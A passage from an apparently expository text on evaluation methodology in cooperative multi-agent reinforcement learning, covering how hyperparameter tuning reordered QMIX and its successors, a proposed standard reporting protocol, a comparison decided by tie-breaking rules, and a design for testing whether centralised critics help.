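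More trials also make a high score by chance more likely. Suppose a method's settings make no difference and its scores have a standard deviation of 5 points between runs. On average, the best of four trials will be about 5 points above the method's true mean, and the best of 50 about 11 points above. Researchers can remove this advantage by repeating the chosen settings in new runs. *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* (2025) goes further and recommends ideally developing a method in one set of environments and comparing it with other methods in a different set.

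**Environment steps** and computing time are different limits on training, and a comparison can reasonably use either. The benchmark paper gave methods without a replay buffer ten times as many steps because they use each step less efficiently but do not generally run more slowly. In StarCraft, it therefore trained MAPPO for 40 million steps and QMIX for four million, whereas Yu and colleagues allowed both up to ten million. Computing time is the better limit in a fast simulator, where steps are plentiful, but on real robots the steps themselves are scarce.

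Algorithms trained for the same number of steps can also make different numbers of updates. If $P$ copies of a simulator run in parallel, each for episodes of $E$ steps, and the algorithm updates once after each round of episodes, $S$ total steps allow $S/(EP)$ updates. Ten million steps in episodes of 100 steps allow 100,000 updates with one copy but only 12,500 with eight. Hu and colleagues found that QMIX learned better policies from the same number of steps when fewer copies ran in parallel, though training took longer and was less stable.

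Implementation details include the optimiser, the exploration schedule, the version of the game and the rule for breaking ties. Papers often omit these details, yet they can affect results more than the idea being tested.

### How tuning changed the ranking of QMIX's successors

Several later methods loosened QMIX's restriction that a higher local value must never lower the joint value, and their papers reported better results in StarCraft. These results were inconsistent across papers, as QPLEX beat QMIX in the QPLEX paper but lost to it in another group's paper.

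Hu and colleagues found other differences in the code. QMIX trained on batches of 128 episodes and collected data from eight parallel simulators, while QPLEX used batches of 32 and one simulator. QPLEX's mixing network was also more than ten times as large as QMIX's. Any of these differences could have affected the comparison.

They then improved QMIX without changing its restriction. Replacing its optimiser, RMSProp, with Adam raised its win rate in Corridor by 100 percentage points. In the battle of six units against eight, reducing exploration over 500,000 steps instead of 100,000 raised the win rate by 38 points, but reducing it over a million steps made learning collapse. A replay buffer of 5,000 episodes gave more stable learning than one of 20,000, which is consistent with the problem of obsolete experience. The table shows QMIX's best median win rates before and after they tuned it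 separately for each battle.

| Battle | QMIX before tuning | QMIX after tuning |
|---|---:|---:|
| Corridor | 0% | 100% |
| Six units against eight | 0% | 93% |
| Eight units against nine, mixed types | 3% | 93% |
| 27 marines against 30 | 56% | 100% |
| MMM2 | 98% | 100% |

IPPO significantly outperformed QMIX in Corridor in 2020. That result is weak evidence for independent learning because QMIX can win every battle there with other settings.

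Hu and colleagues next searched the same kinds of settings for every method, because tuning only QMIX would have been unfair to its successors. They tuned on two battles and used one general configuration per method in all nine hard battles. The averages below also include a predator-prey task, except Qatten's, because they did not test Qatten on it.

| Method | Restriction on the joint value | Eight against nine | Average score |
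|---|---|---:|---:|
| VDN | strongest | 43% | 91.2% |
| QMIX | strong | 75% | 94.9% |
| Qatten | strong | 62% | 92.7% |
| QPLEX | medium | 68% | 92.5% |
| Weighted QMIX | weak | 56% | 90.5% |
| LICA | none | 0% | 29.2% |

QMIX came first by a small margin. Except for LICA, the methods in the table tied in four of the nine battles, and each had only five runs. Their widest gap was in the battle of eight units against nine, one of the two used for tuning. Hu and colleagues conclude that performance falls as the restriction weakens, but VDN, which has the strongest restriction, scored lower than QMIX. It is safer to conclude that the reported advantages of QMIX's successors disappeared once all the methods had similar tuning.

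LICA's low score is harder to interpret. Its original results came from 64 million training steps, but here it had ten million and a critic about 76 times smaller than the original. These limits make the settings more alike across methods, but they may also have prevented LICA from working well. An engineer looking for the best-performing team of agents would also want to see results for LICA with its original network.

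Hu and colleagues also ran a cleaner test of the restriction, using an actor-critic method they built called RIIT. Its agents do not choose actions from the joint value, so the restriction is optional. Deleting the operation that keeps the mixing weights from becoming negative removes the restriction without changing the rest of the network. In tests on StarCraft and a predator-prey task, RIIT learned better with the restriction, but they expect less restricted methods to suit tasks in which agents' interests conflict.

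### What published comparisons leave out

Missing details make such problems hard to detect. *Towards a Standardised Performance Evaluation Protocol for Cooperative MARL* (Gorsane, Mahjoub and colleagues, 2022) analysed 75 papers on cooperative deep reinforcement learning published from 2016 to 2022. A third gave no proper measure of uncertainty. Many did not report the frequency of testing or the number of test episodes. About 40 per cent of the papers from 2021 had no ablation study, an experiment that removes one component of a method to measure its effect.

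QMIX's reported scores in the same StarCraft battles also differed widely between papers. In one battle, MMM2, the game version and the length of training explained part of the spread, but scores still differed between papers that matched on both and on every other reported detail.

The choice of battles can also change a conclusion. Gorsane and colleagues reanalysed the original data from the StarCraft challenge, which covered 14 battles with five runs per method. Across all 14, QMIX was better than VDN. On a subset of two easy, two medium and two hard battles, a typical selection for a paper, the two methods performed equally well and VDN learned faster.

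To make results easier to compare, they propose a standard protocol.

| Part of the experiment | Default |
|---|---|
| Training length | 2 million steps for methods with a replay buffer, 20 million for those without |
| Training runs | 10 for each method and task |
| Tests during training | 32 episodes every 10,000 steps |
| Final test | 320 episodes with the best joint policy found in training |
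| Measures | return, plus the task's own measure, such as win rate |
| Combined score | interquartile mean with a 95 per cent confidence interval |
| Tuning | the same computing budget for every baseline |
| Publication | all settings, computing requirements, code and raw results |

The interquartile mean is the average of the middle half of the scores. If eight runs score 0, 0.1, 0.8, 0.8, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 1, the ordinary mean is 0.675 and the interquartile mean is 0.85. To get the confidence interval, researchers repeatedly draw runs at random from the results for each task, allowing repeats, and recalculate the interquartile mean each time.

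The interquartile mean hides the two failed runs in this example. This matters for centralised critics because Lyu and colleagues found that some runs using them struggled in navigation tasks that decentralised critics solved reliably. Gorsane and colleagues also ask for performance profiles, which show the share of runs above each score and would reveal the failures.

Before combining results across tasks, the protocol rescales each return $G$ to $(G - G_{\min})/(G_{\max} - G_{\min})$, where $G_{\min}$ and $G_{\max}$ are the lowest and highest returns of all the methods on that task. A method's score therefore depends on which other methods are included. If two methods earn 8 and 10, they score 0 and 1. Adding a third method that earns 0 raises the first method's score from 0 to 0.8.

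Researchers disagree about whether to combine results across tasks. *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* advises against it because the ranking of algorithms can vary with the environment, the settings and the length of training. Separate results for each task are more useful for comparing paradigms, because joint information seems to help most when an agent's partners have information it needs, and an average over many tasks could hide that.

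The protocol works well for finding the best method, but it does not isolate the value of information. Two methods can both follow it and still differ in critic input, parameter sharing and network size.

Singh, Mahjoub and colleagues (2023), in *How much can change in a year?*, added 29 papers from April to December 2022 and found little improvement. QMIX's scores still varied between papers. The share of papers that reported their number of test runs fell from 75 per cent in 2021 to 63 per cent in 2022. Papers were also dropping independent learners as baselines. Without such a baseline, a paper can show that one CTDE method outperforms another, but not that centralised training helped.

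### A comparison decided by a tie-breaking rule

Atif and colleagues compared independent Q-learning with central Q-learning, in which a team keeps one value table for its joint actions. The central learner resembles Claus and Boutilier's joint-action learners. It is not a CTDE method such as QMIX or MAPPO, so the study is more informative about how to run a comparison than about CTDE.

Two predators chased two prey on grids of 5×5 and 8×8 cells. All four agents observed every agent's position. The researchers varied which side was faster and whether moving used up stamina, which gave six settings per grid. One predator could catch a prey alone, and an episode ended after two captures or 200 steps. Agents trained for 200,000 episodes, with ten random seeds for each main condition. The researchers tested all four combinations of independent and central learning for predators and prey.

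Each agent chose among five actions, so a central table had 25 joint actions for every state. Each member of a central team averaged the values over its partner's five actions and picked the action with the highest average. Central learners did worse as both predators and prey. On the larger grid, all 24 comparisons favoured independent learners, and on the smaller one, 22 of 24 did so significantly.

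In these comparisons, both methods broke ties between equally valued actions at random. In the usual code, only central learners do this, while independent learners pick the first action in the list, which is a move to the right. Atif and colleagues tested both versions. The table shows how much longer captures took when both sides used central learning than when both used independent learning, so negative numbers mean that captures were faster with central learning.

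| Setting on the 8×8 grid | Different tie rules | Both random |
|---|---:|---:|
| Equal speed | +5.5 | −5.6 |
| Equal speed, limited stamina | +6.4 | −10.9 |
| Faster predators | +8.4 | +0.4 |
| Faster predators, limited stamina | +6.2 | −5.8 |
| Faster prey | +0.2 | −6.2 |
| Faster prey, limited stamina | +13.4 | −4.6 |

Matching the tie rules changed the winner in four of the six settings. On the smaller grid, the tie rule changed capture times by at most two steps.

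The larger grid was more sensitive because the agents had explored little of it. It has about 11.3 million states, so a central table has about 280 million entries, but 200,000 episodes of at most 200 steps provide at most 40 million steps. All values started at zero and most rewards were negative, so untried actions often tied for the highest value. Independent predators had never tried their table's highest-ranked action in 51 to 82 per cent of the situations they met, and central predators in 87 to 94 per cent, so the tie rule determined many of their moves.

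The matched results can still mislead. Captures were mostly faster when both sides learned centrally, but this was because central learning weakened the prey more than it weakened the predators. Testing each type of predator against the same prey avoids mistaking weaker prey for better predators.

The researchers also measured coordination directly, and fixed their predictions for the smaller grid in advance. To count as coordinated, a pair of predators had to gain more from hunting together than each gained with a random partner. The pair also had to catch prey together, or approach from opposite sides, more often than random predators did. On the smaller grid, trained predators often arrived at a capture together, but usually from the same side. They met the full definition in only two of 24 cases, and central predators never met it.

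Acting on the best joint action cut capture time by 42 per cent in the one small-grid setting where it clearly helped. Even there, the pair caught prey together no more often than random predators would. On the larger grid, it made capture 6 to 15 per cent slower than averaging did, in every setting and with every seed.

Atif and colleagues propose three checks for comparisons that use tables of values:

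1. Play trained agents and random agents against the same random opponents, to confirm that training worked.
2. Measure how many states and joint actions the agents tried, and how often they had never tried the action they ranked highest.
3. Use the same tie rule for every method, and report it.

Agents on the larger grid passed the first check in every setting, so it would not have exposed the problem. The second check did.

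The study's task never required teamwork, and the study did not include a version in which a capture needs two predators. It tested only two small grids, two agents per team and one set of learning settings, which was not tuned for each method. The results also depended on extra rewards for approaching prey or keeping away from predators. Without these rewards, when predators and prey moved at equal speed, the gap between hunts with central learners on both sides and those with independent learners shrank to at most 1.4 steps. The tie rule may not matter in neural networks, where exact ties are rare, but poor coverage of joint actions still could.

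### Testing whether a centralised critic helps

The claim that a centralised critic helps must be made more precise before it can be tested. One precise version is that a critic with access to the joint history leads to a higher final return than one with only the agent's own history, given the same policies, reward and training budget. The 2021 study by Lyu and colleagues is a good example to follow because it changed only the critic. A fuller experiment could train PPO agents with five kinds of critic.

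| Critic | Input |
|---|---|
| Local | the agent's own history |
| Placebo | the agent's own history, plus partners' histories from an unrelated episode |
| Joint | the joint history |
| State-only | the true state |
| History-state | the joint history and the true state |

The placebo has the same network as the joint critic but no information about what the partners are currently doing. An earlier study of value factorisation used a similar control, replacing the state with random vectors. Suppose teams win 60 per cent of the time with the local critic, 55 per cent with the placebo and 63 per cent with the joint critic. The longer input then lowers the win rate by 5 points, and the partners' histories raise it by 8. Comparing only the local and joint critics would show the net gain of 3 points but not the two separate effects.

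Including the two critics with access to the state helps separate the benefit of the state from the benefit of the partners' histories. A state-only critic can be biased, so its failure would not show that the state is useless. Lyu and colleagues recommend the history-state critic for unfamiliar tasks, so it is the strongest choice if the aim is to find the best team.

In a fair comparison, every agent should have its own policy network and critic, even in the joint version, because a single critic for the whole team would introduce parameter sharing. The reward, optimiser, batch size, number of steps and number of updates should match across versions, and every critic should estimate the same kind of value. Each version should get the same number of tuning trials, and the final results should come from new runs. Because parameter sharing can change scores so much, the researchers should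 then repeat the local, placebo and joint versions with shared networks.

**Which tasks to use.** At least three are necessary, with a written prediction for each.

- In a task where every agent observes the full state, the local and joint critics should perform about equally. A large gap would point to a programming error or poor tuning.
- In Move Box, the distant target is worth more but needs both agents. Theory predicts that a joint critic will not help them choose it, because its average effect on the policies is the same as a local critic's.
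- In the StarCraft battles where only one unit can see each enemy, partners hold vital information. If a joint critic helps anywhere, it should help here.

The number of runs needed depends on how much the scores vary. Yu and colleagues made six runs per method. With 27 marines against 30, MAPPO led IPPO by 24 points, and the standard deviations imply a margin of error of roughly 10 points. With six units against eight, MAPPO led by 4 points with a margin of about 27, so that gap could easily be chance. Narrowing the second margin to 5 points would take about 170 runs of each method. Twenty runs, as in most of Lyu and colleagues' tests, is a sensible start, but more are needed if the margin is too wide to answer the question.

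Such experiments take a lot of computation. Those in the benchmark paper took almost 139,000 hours of processor time, not counting tuning. If computing time is limited, it is better to drop tasks or the state-only critic than to cut the number of runs.

**What to report.** For each task, the researchers should publish:

- every run's final return, and the difference between critics with a confidence interval;
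- learning curves against both environment steps and computing time;
- each critic's exact inputs and number of parameters;
- the settings they searched, the number of trials and the rule for choosing between them;
- the critic's prediction error and the variation in policy updates, which would show whether a joint critic trades one for the other;
- measures of teamwork, such as conflicts or idle time, divided by the number of opportunities for them, as Cardei and colleagues recommend.

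If the joint critic outperforms the local one but not the placebo, the gain is more likely to come from the larger network than from the partners' information. If it outperforms both, but only in the StarCraft battles, the claim should cover only tasks where partners hold vital information. If only the history-state critic does well, the benefit probably comes from the state. A negative result would apply only to centralised critics for PPO, because other CTDE methods, such as QMIX, use joint information differently.
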